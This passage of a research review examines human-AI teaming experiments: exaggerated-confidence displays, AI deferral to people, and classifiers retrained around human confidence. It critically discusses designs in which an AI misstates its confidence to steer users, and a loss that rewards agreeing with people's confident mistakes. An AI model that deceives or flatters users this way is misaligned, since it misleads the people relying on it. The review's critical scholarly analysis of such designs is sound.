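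The results may not carry over to a real model. An average of human answers tends to have low confidence on questions people find difficult, and its mistakes are likely to be ones people also make. But a trained classifier can be confidently wrong about things people find obvious, and a display that exaggerates its confidence would make those mistakes look even more certain.

### Misleading people to help them

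Vodrahalli and colleagues raise the ethical objection that changing the confidence may mislead the user, and agree that in their experiments it can. They call the work a demonstration of why designers should model human behaviour, and say that the methods "are not currently suitable for practical use". Later in the paper they argue that their approach could be deployed if the model of human behaviour were accurate enough. An accurate model would make the exaggeration more effective, but it would not answer the objection that the exaggeration misleads users.

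The adjusted display mainly harms people who have a good reason to disagree. When the adviser only slightly favours an answer, a careful person should look again, but the display hides the adviser's doubt. The fitted behaviour model predicted that people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confidently wrong. Participants gained from the exaggeration on average because the adviser was usually right, but the display gave them no way to recognise when it was wrong.

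Hilgard and colleagues had a related worry about their own method. A system that corrects people's biases must first learn them, and that information could hurt the user if someone mishandled it. They also note that the system's goals may differ from its users' goals. The faces their system displayed did not state a false probability, but a system trained to produce particular decisions could lead people towards whatever outcome its owner prefers.

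Deception may also stop working. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that each person behaves the same way throughout, though they note that people may adapt to an AI over time. Their participants had little chance to adapt, because they answered 32 questions and got no feedback on whether they or the adviser had been right. With feedback, as in the assembly-line game of Bansal and colleagues, they might have learned to discount the displayed confidence. People who regularly saw 95% confidence from an adviser that was right 80% of the time would have good reason to ignore its confidence even when it was justified.

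## When the AI hands cases to people: deferral experiments, 2019–2023

The computer-generated faces and exaggerated confidence figures were meant to influence how people use an AI's output. Under deferral, the AI hands some cases to people, so the team's accuracy depends on how well they do on those cases. Replay evaluation assumes that they do as well as people did on the same cases without any AI. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2023 bear on that assumption, although one relied on it.

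### Who should delegate?

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a 2019 working paper by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues published in *Information Systems Research* in 2022, compared an AI that hands images to people with people who hand images to an AI. The researchers asked participants to choose the right class from ten options for each of 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The AI was a version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the same collection, which gives each answer a score that estimates its chance of being right. These estimates were good on average, with a mean score of 0.769 on the 100 photographs, of which the classifier got 77 right.

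In August 2018, 449 Mechanical Turk workers went through all 100 photographs, earning 5 cents for each correct answer. One group classified them alone. People in another group could press a button to pass a photograph to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was and earned the 5 cents if it was right, but they didn't see its answer. In the remaining arm, the AI did the delegating, by a simple rule:

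Hand the photograph over if the AI's highest score is below 0.717

The threshold is the average accuracy of the people working alone on the whole set, so the AI keeps a photograph when its estimated chance of being right is higher than that. The table includes a follow-up experiment with 453 new workers, in which people again delegated to the AI.

| Arm | Participants | Accuracy | Photographs people delegated |
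|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 77.0% | – |
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% | – |
| People may delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% | – |
| AI hands over to people | 146 | 87.0% | – |
| Follow-up: people may delegate | 150 | 74.8% | 13.1% |
| Follow-up: people get advice on when to delegate | 157 | 76.7% | 34.2% |
| Follow-up: program delegates when people are unsure | 146 | 77.5% | 33.5% |

When the AI delegated, the team did much better than either partner alone. When people delegated, they did slightly better than people working alone, but the difference was not significant (p = .12), and they scored below the AI. A participant who delegated all 100 cases would have matched the AI's score of 77%.

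However, the 87.0% comes from a replay. Participants in that arm saw the same screens as the people working alone and classified all 100 photographs. Fügener and colleagues applied the rule afterwards, using each participant's answers only where the AI would have handed the photograph over. They did this so that any difference between the arms would come from the allocation of photographs and not from changes in how people classified them. The replay was careful. The threshold came from one group of people and the scored answers from another, accuracy stayed above 84% for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. But nobody in the experiment received a set of photographs that an AI had found difficult, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have classified such a set.

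### Why people delegated badly

The team would have reached 89.9% if every photograph had gone to whichever partner could classify it. The AI's rule gained 10 of the 12.9 points between the AI's own score and 89.9%. People's choices gained about 2.4 of the 18.2 points between their own score and 89.9%.

Fügener and colleagues argue that people lacked *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what they do and don't know. Among the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, participants delegated the more difficult ones more often, as they should. Among the 41 harder photographs, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

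The follow-up experiment tested this explanation against two others: that people dislike using an AI, and that they don't know a good strategy for delegating. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group was advised to delegate any photograph they rated below 4, and for another group the program delegated those photographs automatically. People followed the advice, and delegation rose from 13% to about a third, so they were not very reluctant to use the AI. But accuracy only reached the level of the AI working alone.

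People working alone were wrong on about 28% of the photographs. A person with perfect self-knowledge would have delegated those, and the AI would have got nearly two-thirds of them right. People in the two strategy groups delegated more than 28%, but chose the wrong photographs.

Participants' certainty ratings partly tracked their accuracy. In the group without a strategy, people were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4, 68% of those rated 3 and 43% of those rated 1. But on the 41 harder photographs, average certainty did not reliably rise with accuracy, so people could not tell the merely difficult ones from those that almost everyone got wrong.

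Poor self-knowledge may be only part of the explanation. If people in the automatic group were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the group's 77.5% overall accuracy implies that the AI was right on only about 59% of those it received, well below its usual 77%. The photographs that made people doubtful were probably hard for the AI too, so handing them over helped little. The AI delegated better because its score measured its own uncertainty fairly well, and people could still classify many of the photographs it was uncertain about.

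Feedback did not help in a February 2021 experiment by Fügener and colleagues. They showed 141 people their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph, and compared them with a group that got no feedback. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without, and both groups delegated about 12% of the photographs. Both groups were much less accurate than the 2018 participants, which the researchers attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic, so the experiment is weak evidence that feedback never works.

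Reducing the resolution of the photographs cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People working alone scored 48.1%, and those who could delegate scored 51.2%. In another replay, the AI's rule still added about nine points to the AI's own accuracy.

Later experiments found that people also need to know more about the AI and the task. In *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024), 240 participants judged from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and could delegate cases to an AI. Some learned how the data were distributed, some learned how well the AI did on different groups of people, and some learned both. Only those who learned both achieved better team results than the control group.

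People are also slow to change their minds about an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Those who were more confident that the AI would be right delegated more. After seeing evidence, participants revised that confidence only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. To delegate well, a person therefore needs an accurate view of both partners, but the participants in 2018 knew only the AI's overall accuracy.

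### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues gave people photographs that an AI had actually deferred, and varied what the participants knew about it. Participants had to say whether each Serengeti camera-trap photograph contained an animal. About seven in ten such photographs are empty because wind or heat can set off the camera, so an AI that filters out the blanks would save volunteers a lot of work.

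Their AI gives each photograph a score m(x) between 0 (no animal) and 1 (animal), and defers when the score falls between two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. To choose the thresholds, they tried the possible pairs on a grid, used volunteers' stored labels as the human answers, and looked for the pair that solved:

maximise team accuracy(θ₁, θ₂), subject to: share of photographs deferred ≤ r

The researchers used replay evaluation to design a system. Their accuracy measure gave equal weight to photographs with and without animals, and they settled on deferring about 1% of photographs to people. At that rate, people would review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of about 302.

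On a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the rule deferred 1,297. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it handled itself and 57.7% of those deferred, so the rule was good at finding photographs on which the AI was less accurate. However, the rule chose photographs by the AI's score alone, without checking whether people could do better on each one.

For the live study, 198 participants recruited through Prolific learned about the AI and its deferral rule, and practised on ten examples, in nine of which the AI was right. Each then judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages:

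- no message about the AI
- a message that the AI had deferred
- the AI's prediction, such as "no animal present"
- the deferral message and the prediction together

The researchers did not tell participants that all 80 photographs were deferred. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, and varied which message went with each photograph.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they got no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred (p < .001). The published averages imply that they were right about 59% of the time when told about the deferral and shown the AI's prediction, and between 56% and 57% when shown only the prediction. On average, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 points and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4.

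The AI's prediction did harm because it swayed people more when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those the AI had got wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, which left little room for improvement. Where it was wrong, they were close to guessing, and unsure people are easier to sway. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points among people with low confidence and by 4.5 among people with high confidence.

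The practical advice is to tell people the AI deferred, but not what it would have answered. Bondi and colleagues did not expect this to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the prediction affected them slightly differently. The same kind of message can do harm in other work, as it did with the clinicians mentioned earlier.

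Bondi and colleagues think the message helped because people took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not record response times, so they couldn't check. Another possible explanation is that participants relaxed on the photographs not marked as deferred, believing the AI had handled them. Every participant saw both kinds and had just learned that the AI defers when it is unsure. In a working system, people would receive only deferred photographs, so this contrast, and perhaps some of the gain, would disappear.

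It is also doubtful that these participants would have improved the system much. Without seeing the AI's prediction, they were right on about 66% of the photographs the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong. Weighting those figures by the AI's actual accuracy on deferred photographs gives people an accuracy of roughly 60% on them, only about two points above the AI's. Replay had used the Serengeti volunteers' labels, so the live study changed both the people and what they knew, and we cannot tell from it how much of any shortfall came from each.

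### Cases chosen to suit people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a model that learned from human answers which images to delegate to people. They used 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, such as airplane, bear and boat, distorted with visual noise to make them harder to classify. Mechanical Turk annotators had already labelled the photographs, and the researchers picked one label at random for each.

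They trained two neural networks. The classifier learned from the correct labels to name the object in a photograph, and the other network learned from human labels to predict whether a person would name it correctly. The system handed a photograph to a person when the second network's confidence in the person was higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This rule estimated human accuracy for each photograph, whereas Fügener's compared the AI's score with one fixed figure for human accuracy.

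The final sample was 196 Prolific participants, who each classified 20 photographs. In the *delegation* arm, people knew that the AI would label some photographs itself and pass others to them, and they saw five that it had already labelled. In the *hidden delegation* arm, people classified photographs from the same delegated set but didn't know that an AI had selected them. People in the *human-alone* arm got a random selection from the whole test set.

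| Measure | Delegation | Hidden delegation | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Task satisfaction (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI was right on 75.8% of the whole test set but only 60% of the photographs it delegated to people. Combining people's accuracy on the delegated photographs with the AI's accuracy on the rest gives a team accuracy of 80.0%, significantly better than the AI or people alone. This result shows complementarity. People answered the delegated photographs live, but the AI's share of the result was still calculated offline.

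Hidden delegation separates the effect of which cases people get from the effect of knowing that the AI delegated them. People in that arm did 16.6 points better than people who got random photographs with the same instructions, so the gain came from getting photographs that people find easy. Knowing about the delegation added only 0.8 points (p = .93). A replay using answers from people who knew nothing about the AI would have predicted a team accuracy of 79.9%, almost exactly the live result.

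The told and untold groups were small, however. If they were of similar size, each had about 65 people, and the data would be compatible with an effect of up to roughly four points in either direction. That range includes the 3.5-point gain that Bondi and colleagues found. Their participants also had more room to improve by concentrating, since they were barely doing better than chance, whereas Hemmer's were already right on more than four photographs in five.

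Hemmer and colleagues concluded that delegation improved performance and satisfaction by increasing self-efficacy. Their statistical model splits each gain into a part associated with higher self-efficacy and a remainder. Among people who knew about the delegation, accuracy rose by 3.44 photographs out of 20, and self-efficacy accounted for 0.47 of that, or about 14%. Even if the interpretation is right, most of the improvement in accuracy has another cause. Self-efficacy accounted for most of the much smaller rise in satisfaction.

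Another problem is that participants rated their self-efficacy after classifying the photographs. People who have just found 20 photographs easy have good reason to feel capable, so the easy photographs could explain both the higher scores and the higher confidence. To show that confidence improves performance, researchers would need to change people's confidence while giving them the same photographs. The higher satisfaction is still a useful finding, since people who receive only the cases an AI hands over might well have found the work frustrating.

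### When most of the cases look alike

Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find, but deferral research with lay participants has continued. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested a side effect of deferral that Hemmer's participants did not face. If one class is rare in the training data, an AI's predictions for it tend to be uncertain, so the AI defers a large share of those cases and people may see mostly one kind of case.

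They first showed that this happens with three existing deferral methods, including the one Hemmer and colleagues used. On chest X-rays, where 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases when set to defer about a tenth of all images. On galaxy photographs, they removed most of one class from the training data. That class then made up about 90% of the deferred images under two of the methods, and 67% under the method Hemmer and colleagues used.

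Next, 300 people on Prolific each sorted 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and the analysis kept the 226 who did not repeatedly leave the browser tab. The images were half smooth and half non-smooth in one arm, while 90% belonged to one class in each of the other two. All three arms had the same instructions and drew images from the same two pools, and nobody got feedback.

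People with the balanced set were right on 75% of images, compared with 65% when most were smooth and 66% when most were not. They did worse on whichever class was more common. People recognised 62% of the smooth images when most images were smooth, 72% when the set was balanced and 79% when few were. By contrast, airport screeners and others who search for rare targets tend to miss them.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a roughly even mix, so after giving the same answer many times in a row they began to doubt it and switched. To test this, the researchers looked at the points where people changed their answer. In the lopsided arms, a change was more likely to be a mistake when it followed a longer run of identical answers, but this was not true in the balanced arm. They ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so the explanation is plausible rather than confirmed.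 The accuracy figures fit it, though. In the mostly smooth arm, people must have answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, when 90% of the images were smooth.

Replay clearly fails here. If a designer had used the balanced group's accuracy on each class to predict results for the other two mixes, the estimates would have been about 73% for the mostly smooth set and 77% for the mostly non-smooth one. People scored about 8 and 11 points lower. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be easy to try, but they did not test it.

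### Did people work as well on handed-over cases?

People who knew that an AI had chosen their cases did about as well as people who didn't know, and slightly better on the Serengeti photographs. Accuracy did fall when people saw an unreliable AI prediction beside a deferred case, and when they received a lopsided mix of cases. Evaluations that replay previously recorded human answers don't capture either effect.

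How much this matters for the team depends on how far people are ahead of the AI on the cases they receive:

Gain over the AI alone = share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Hemmer's published figures imply that the system handed over about 17% of the photographs, on which people were 24.5 points more accurate than the AI, for a gain of 4.2 points. If a lopsided mix had cut people's accuracy by 11 points, the team would still have gained about 2.3. The gain would have disappeared only if people's accuracy had fallen to the AI's 60%. On the Serengeti photographs, people were only about two points more accurate than the AI on the fewer than 1% of cases deferred to them, so even a small drop would have eliminated the advantage. Even if people had made no mistakes on those cases, overall accuracy would have risen by less than half a point, so the main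 argument for deferral is the hours of work saved by letting the AI handle the rest.

A deferral rule therefore has to find cases that the AI is bad at and people are good at. Hemmer's system learned to do this from human labels, and its gain held when new people did the work. The Serengeti rule used human labels only to set two cut-offs on the AI's score, and sent people photographs that were almost as hard for them as for the AI.

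These sessions were also short, at 20, 80 and 150 images, so they provide little evidence about a whole working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a deferral method that models a person's accuracy as a curve that rises with practice and falls with tiredness, and considers how much work the person has already done before sending more. In the galaxy study, accuracy stayed level over all 150 images, so any decline from tiredness must take longer to appear, at least on a task this simple.

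## Retraining the classifier around human confidence, 2024–2026

When an AI only gives advice and hands nothing over, a designer who wants a better team has to fit the model to how people use its recommendations. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) retrained an image classifier for people who follow advice mainly when they are unsure of themselves, then randomly assigned participants to work with either the new classifier or a standard one. This is probably the most direct live test of training a classifier on a team loss, since earlier live experiments had changed the game partner, the display or the hand-over rule.

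### From a threshold to a training weight

The accept-or-solve formula of Bansal and colleagues assumed a person who was equally good at every case. Mahmood and colleagues let the person's confidence vary from case to case, because several earlier experiments had found that people follow advice more often when they doubt their own answer. Let C be a person's confidence in their own answer, between 0 and 1, and let τ be the threshold below which they turn to the AI. The behaviour model is:

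Final decision = h(x) if C > τ, otherwise m(x)

If the designer knows the threshold τ, training should count only the cases at or below it, and weight them equally, because the person will ignore the model on every case above it.

In practice the threshold is unknown and differs between people and from one moment to the next. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treated it as random, with F(t) as the probability that it is t or lower. For a case with confidence C, the best weight follows in a few steps:

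1. The person keeps their own answer if the threshold is below C, which happens with probability F(C).
2. They follow the model with the remaining probability, 1 − F(C).
3. The expected loss on the case is F(C) · ℓ(h(x), y) + (1 − F(C)) · ℓ(m(x), y).
4. Training cannot change the first term, which depends only on the person. To minimise the team loss, the designer therefore minimises the average of (1 − F(C)) · ℓ(m(x), y).

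The best weight for each training case is therefore 1 − F(C). If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, F(C) equals C and the weight is 1 − C. A model's mistake on an image that people are 30% confident about then counts seven times as much as a mistake on one they are 90% confident about, whereas standard training gives both the same weight.

This rule gives almost no weight to cases that people get confidently wrong. People most need correcting in these cases, but someone who follows the threshold rule would ignore the correction. The derivation also assumes that F stays the same whatever the model does. But someone who has just seen the AI label a golf ball as a parachute may be less willing to take its advice on the next image.

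### Simulated admissions officers

Mahmood and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. Test scores mattered more for the privileged applicants, who made up three-quarters of the total, and grades mattered more for the rest. The simulated admissions officers were right on 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of the others. A standard model did best on the privileged applicants, where the officers needed little help.

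The weighted model improved the team most when its weights matched the officers' actual distribution of thresholds. Weights based on a wrong distribution still gave a clear gain in most cases, but not when the officers' actual thresholds were mostly very low or very high. The simple weight 1 − C worked reasonably well as a default, and Mahmood and colleagues used it in most of the rest of the study, including the live experiment.

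The gain was larger when the officers and the standard model were good at the same cases. Otherwise, the standard model already complemented the officers and reweighting changed little. Weighting by confidence also beat weighting by accuracy, especially when the officers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting by accuracy puts more weight on cases that officers get wrong but feel sure about, and officers ignore the model on those cases.

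The researchers programmed these simulated officers to follow the threshold rule. The simulations therefore test the training method for people who behave this way, and only a live study could show whether real people do.

### Measuring confidence by agreement

For the live study, Mahmood and colleagues chose ten classes from ImageNet and called the set WoofNette. Five were easily recognized objects: church, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. The other five were dogs that most people find hard to tell apart, such as the Australian terrier, the border terrier and the dingo. The set had 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images, all small.

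The weights required a confidence figure for every training image. In a pilot study, 206 Mechanical Turk workers each classified 18 images, drawn from 500 of the training images, without AI help. For each image, the researchers used the share of workers who gave the most common answer as a stand-in for confidence. If six of nine workers chose "dingo", C was 0.67 and the weight was 0.33. They then trained a neural network to predict this agreement for the thousands of images that no worker had seen.

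The paper reports 4,644 pilot answers, about nine per image, from 206 people who classified 18 images each. That many people would have given only 3,708 answers, and 4,644 would have required 258 people, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

Agreement measures how hard an image is for a crowd, but this may differ from how sure any one person feels. Someone who owns a border terrier will be confident about an image on which other workers split their votes. With about nine answers per image, the measure is also coarse. Mahmood and colleagues point out that a crowd can agree on a wrong answer. This suits their method, since people who confidently agree on a mistake would not listen to the AI. Neither the pilot workers nor the later participants rated their own confidence, so the experiment tested the method as a whole but not the threshold rule separately.

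### The live comparison

Both classifiers were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Full training would have made them so accurate that people could add little, so Mahmood and colleagues stopped training each one when it reached 65% accuracy, close to how well people did in the pilot. On the full test set, the standard model was right on 69% of images and the team-trained model on 65%.

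Mechanical Turk workers in the United States completed a tutorial and classified one example correctly before starting. Each then classified 18 of 300 test images with advice from one model. Workers earned $1.20, and those who were right on more than 70% of images got another 5 cents for each correct answer. After dropping workers who failed either of two attention checks, the researchers had 130 participants and 2,340 answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people alone come from the pilot, which used different images.

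| Images | Answers | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Team-trained model alone | Team with standard model | Team with team-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,144 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
| Dogs | 1,196 | 46 | 61 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| High predicted confidence | 1,148 | 72 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 85 |
| Low predicted confidence | 1,192 | 47 | 61 | 70 | 57 | 65 |
| All | 2,340 | 66 | 73 | 67 | 68 | 75 |

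People with the team-trained model were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those with the standard model (p < .001). The theory had predicted this result, even though the team-trained model was less accurate alone.

The team using the standard model did worse than that model alone, which is the usual outcome in this field. The other team did eight points better than its own AI and nine points better than the pilot workers, which meets the definition of complementarity. The comparison with the AI is fairly secure because the researchers measured both the team and the AI on the images in the experiment. The comparison with people is weaker because there was no new human-alone arm, and crowd workers' accuracy can differ a lot between recruitments, as it did for Fügener and colleagues. The pilot figures for high and low confidence also average about 60% rather than 66%, so the pilot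 images can't have been split evenly between the two groups.

The best single member available was the standard model, which was right on 73% of these images. The team with the team-trained model beat it by less than two points, a gap that 130 people are too few to separate from chance. The seven-point gain is over the other team, which would have done better by copying its AI every time.

### Where the gain came from

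About 70% of the overall improvement came from dogs, where the team-trained model was ten points more accurate than the standard one and people using it were nine points more accurate. This part of the result fits the theory, since people are unsure about terriers and a model that identifies terriers more accurately helps them.

If people had relied on whichever partner was better at each type of image, teams would have scored 73% with the standard model, which matched people on objects and beat them on dogs. They would have scored 78% with the team-trained model, using their own judgement on objects and the model's on dogs. The live teams scored about five and four points below these figures, respectively. The change in model alone could therefore have contributed about five points, slightly less than the actual gain.

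The results on objects are harder to explain. The team-trained model was right on 63% of objects, 23 points fewer than the standard model, yet people who used it did four points better. Mahmood and colleagues call the four-point difference insignificant in their text, but their table marks it as significant at p < .001. The text is almost certainly right. If the two arms were of equal size, a simple test on about 570 answers per arm gives p of about .07. Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 18 answers from each person as independent.

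Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object images are still hard for people, and that the team-trained model helped with those. To test this, they split the images at the median predicted confidence. If the explanation were right, the gain should have disappeared on the high-confidence images, but it was still four points there, even though the team-trained model was 21 points less accurate than the standard one. The table marks that gain as highly significant too, but the same rough test again gives about .07.

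Chance may account for most of these four points. People who saw the AI make obvious mistakes on churches and golf balls may also have checked its advice more carefully on everything they could judge for themselves, while people with the standard model may have trusted it and copied some of its errors. That would fit the standard-model team's 82% on objects, which was below both its AI and the pilot workers. Testing this explanation would require data on how often participants followed the advice, but the published results give only accuracy.

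Early stopping also limits what a designer can learn from the experiment. When training stops early, weighting hard images more heavily determines which ones the network learns first. A network trained for longer could learn both the dogs and the objects, and the difference between the two models would probably shrink. The gains from joint training shrank in this way when Wilder and colleagues used larger models. In further simulations, Mahmood and colleagues found that the team-trained model kept its advantage over a range of stopping points, though the size of the advantage changed. The method looks most useful where the AI can't become good at everything because data are scarce or the cases are too varied.

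### Correcting people and keeping their trust

Two of the three researchers, Mahmood (now publishing as Hasan Amin) and Yin, later gave up the assumption that the model's behaviour has no effect on people's willingness to follow it. The team loss of Amin and colleagues builds in their rule that people trust an AI less the more it contradicts them when they feel sure. Call the confident cases A and the unsure cases B, and write "disagreement" for the rate of contradiction on A, which is also the chance that an unsure person ignores the AI. The team loss becomes:

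Team loss = person's loss on A + model's loss on B + (person's loss on B − model's loss on B) × disagreement on A

Training can't change the first term. The second rewards a model that is right where people are unsure, as in the 2024 method. The third is new and represents the help people miss because contradictions have made them ignore the AI.

The second and third terms interact because losing people's trust adds more team errors when the model's advice is better. Suppose people are wrong on half of the unsure cases. If the model is wrong on 30% of them, every ten points of disagreement on confident cases adds two points to the team's error rate on unsure ones. If the model is wrong on only 15%, the same disagreement adds 3.5 points.

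The formula also counts it as harmful when the AI correctly contradicts a confident person. It assumes that confident people never change their minds, so the correction achieves nothing and reduces their trust in the AI in other cases. Minimising this loss therefore means having the AI agree with people's confident mistakes. But in the Serengeti study by Bondi and colleagues, the AI's prediction swayed even highly confident participants a little, so an AI that withheld its disagreement would lose the chance to correct them.

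A milder way to increase agreement is to make the model more accurate on cases that people usually get right. For yes-or-no questions on which the person and the model make mistakes independently, Amin and colleagues show that each percentage point of model accuracy gained on cases where the person is confident reduces disagreement by 2α − 1 points, where α is the person's accuracy on those cases. If people are right on 90% of those cases, a one-point gain in model accuracy reduces disagreement by 0.8 points. The reduction is only 0.2 points if they are right on 60%, and zero if they are guessing.

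### Why one model might not be enough

Amin and colleagues argue that a single model can't both win people's trust and correct them well. They consider two ideal models, an aligned specialist that agrees with people as much as possible on cases where they are confident, and a complementary specialist that is as accurate as possible on cases where they are unsure. If these two aims pull a single model's parameters in opposite directions, then each small gain in agreement on the confident cases adds loss on the unsure ones, and the added loss per unit of agreement grows without limit as the model approaches the aligned specialist.

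The proof is for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single straight boundary. If the best boundary for cases where people are confident differs from the best one for cases where they are unsure, a single line has to compromise. A large neural network can tell a dog from a golf ball, so it could imitate people on golf balls and specialise in dogs without much conflict. A pair of specialists with a rule for choosing between them is itself a function from images to labels, which one sufficiently large network could learn. The argument therefore applies to models with limited capacity or training, and the researchers' claim that "one model is not enough" is too broad.

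Their alternative is an ensemble of two models. They train the aligned specialist on people's own answers, mistakes included, and give more weight to images on which people are confident. They train the complementary specialist on the correct answers with the 2024 weights. For each new case, the system shows the more confident specialist's recommendation, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence. Amin and colleagues prove that this method does almost as well as choosing with perfect knowledge of the person's confidence, provided that the aligned specialist is the more confident one on every case where the person is sure, and is almost as accurate as the other on cases where the person is unsure and the system picks it.

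They also give a lower limit on how much the ensemble reduces the training loss compared with the best single model:

Gain ≥ ½ · (2α − 1) · μ · p(1 − p) · D²

Here p is the share of cases on which people are confident, D measures how far apart the two specialist models' parameters are, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its lowest point. The guaranteed gain is largest when the two kinds of case are equally common. It falls by almost two-thirds when the mix goes from 50:50 to 90:10, because p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.09. A hospital where nearly all cases are routine for its doctors would gain little from a second model.

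In simulations with invented college applicants, the gains matched these predictions and also appeared with decision trees, small neural networks and other kinds of model. However, the ensemble had access to each applicant's group, while the single models used only grades and test scores. Some of the ensemble's advantage may have come from that extra information.

### An ensemble that nobody used

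The most prominent results of Amin and colleagues come from the WoofNette images. Their abstract describes what happens "when humans are assisted by the adaptive AI ensemble", but no new participants took part. The researchers used the pilot answers from the 2024 study to estimate how often people confuse each class with each of the others, and drew simulated answers at those rates. For each test image, they picked a threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8 and applied their behaviour model, which is better than those in most replay evaluations. The appendix adds proofs and more simulations, but no live experiment.

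| Adviser | Adviser alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the new team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble, choosing by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Ensemble, choosing by the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people classified 65.1% of images correctly on their own. Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained for the team, or 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

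The ensemble alone was right on 82.6% of images, 7.5 points better than its simulated team. The team therefore did not achieve complementarity, and these figures would favor removing the person. The comparison with the standard model is also uneven. Amin and colleagues stress that each specialist was less accurate than the standard model, but the ensemble was 13 points more accurate. People who follow a model's advice when they are unsure will usually do better with a much more accurate model, whether or not they have come to trust it. A fairer test would compare the ensemble with a standard model trained until it was also right on about 83% of images.

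### What the live data imply about trust

The 2024 live experiment and the 2026 simulation used the same images and similar complementary models, so the live result is a partial check on the simulated one. Replacing the standard model with the complementary specialist raised team accuracy by 0.8 points in the simulation, while the similarly trained model raised it by almost seven points in the live experiment. The live model was a few points more accurate than the simulated one, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

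The trust penalty may be the reason. A rough estimate treats the object images as the confident cases, as Amin and colleagues roughly do, and assumes that people and the model make mistakes independently. The pilot workers were right on 86% of objects, so they would agree with the standard model on about 74% of objects and with the team-trained one on about 54%. If people followed each model at those rates on dogs, they would get about 57% right with the standard model and 60% with the team-trained one. Their actual accuracy was 55% with the standard model and 64% with the team-trained one.

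If people followed good and bad advice equally often, those figures imply that participants followed the standard model on about 60% of dogs and the team-trained model on about 72%. These estimates are rough because they rely on the pilot for people's unaided skill, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Still, they show no sign that people followed a model less because it was wrong on more than a third of the easy objects. Eighteen images may be too few for trust to fall. People may also have noticed that the AI was bad at golf balls and good at dogs and judged it separately on each, which the formula doesn't allow for.

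Other work suggests that both behaviour models leave out something about the person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. That supports basing the rule on confidence rather than accuracy. It also means that people ignore help on many cases where they need it, and reweighting the training data cannot fix those cases. The same participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If this holds generally, the model can influence a person's own answer h(x), which the derivation of 1 − F(C) treats as fixed. People who put in less effort when the model is confident would do worse on the easy cases, which may also explain the standard-model team's 82% on objects.

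Trust might also be easier to keep if the AI matched people's confidence rather than their answers. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for predictions with two possible outcomes, the best decision policy can be learned more efficiently when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with people's confidence in their own predictions. An AI aligned in this way could in principle still disagree with people about particular cases, so alignment and correction may conflict less than a rule based on counting contradictions implies.

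Live tests of other classifiers retrained for the team are hard to find. The 2026 ensemble is an obvious candidate for one, since the images, the pilot data and the procedure for a live study already exist. More recent live work has tended to optimise the policy for using the model. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), for example, gave participants a learned policy that decides whether to show AI assistance for an email or image. The experiment did not vary how the underlying classifier was trained.

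## Learning from participants which help to give, 2023–2025

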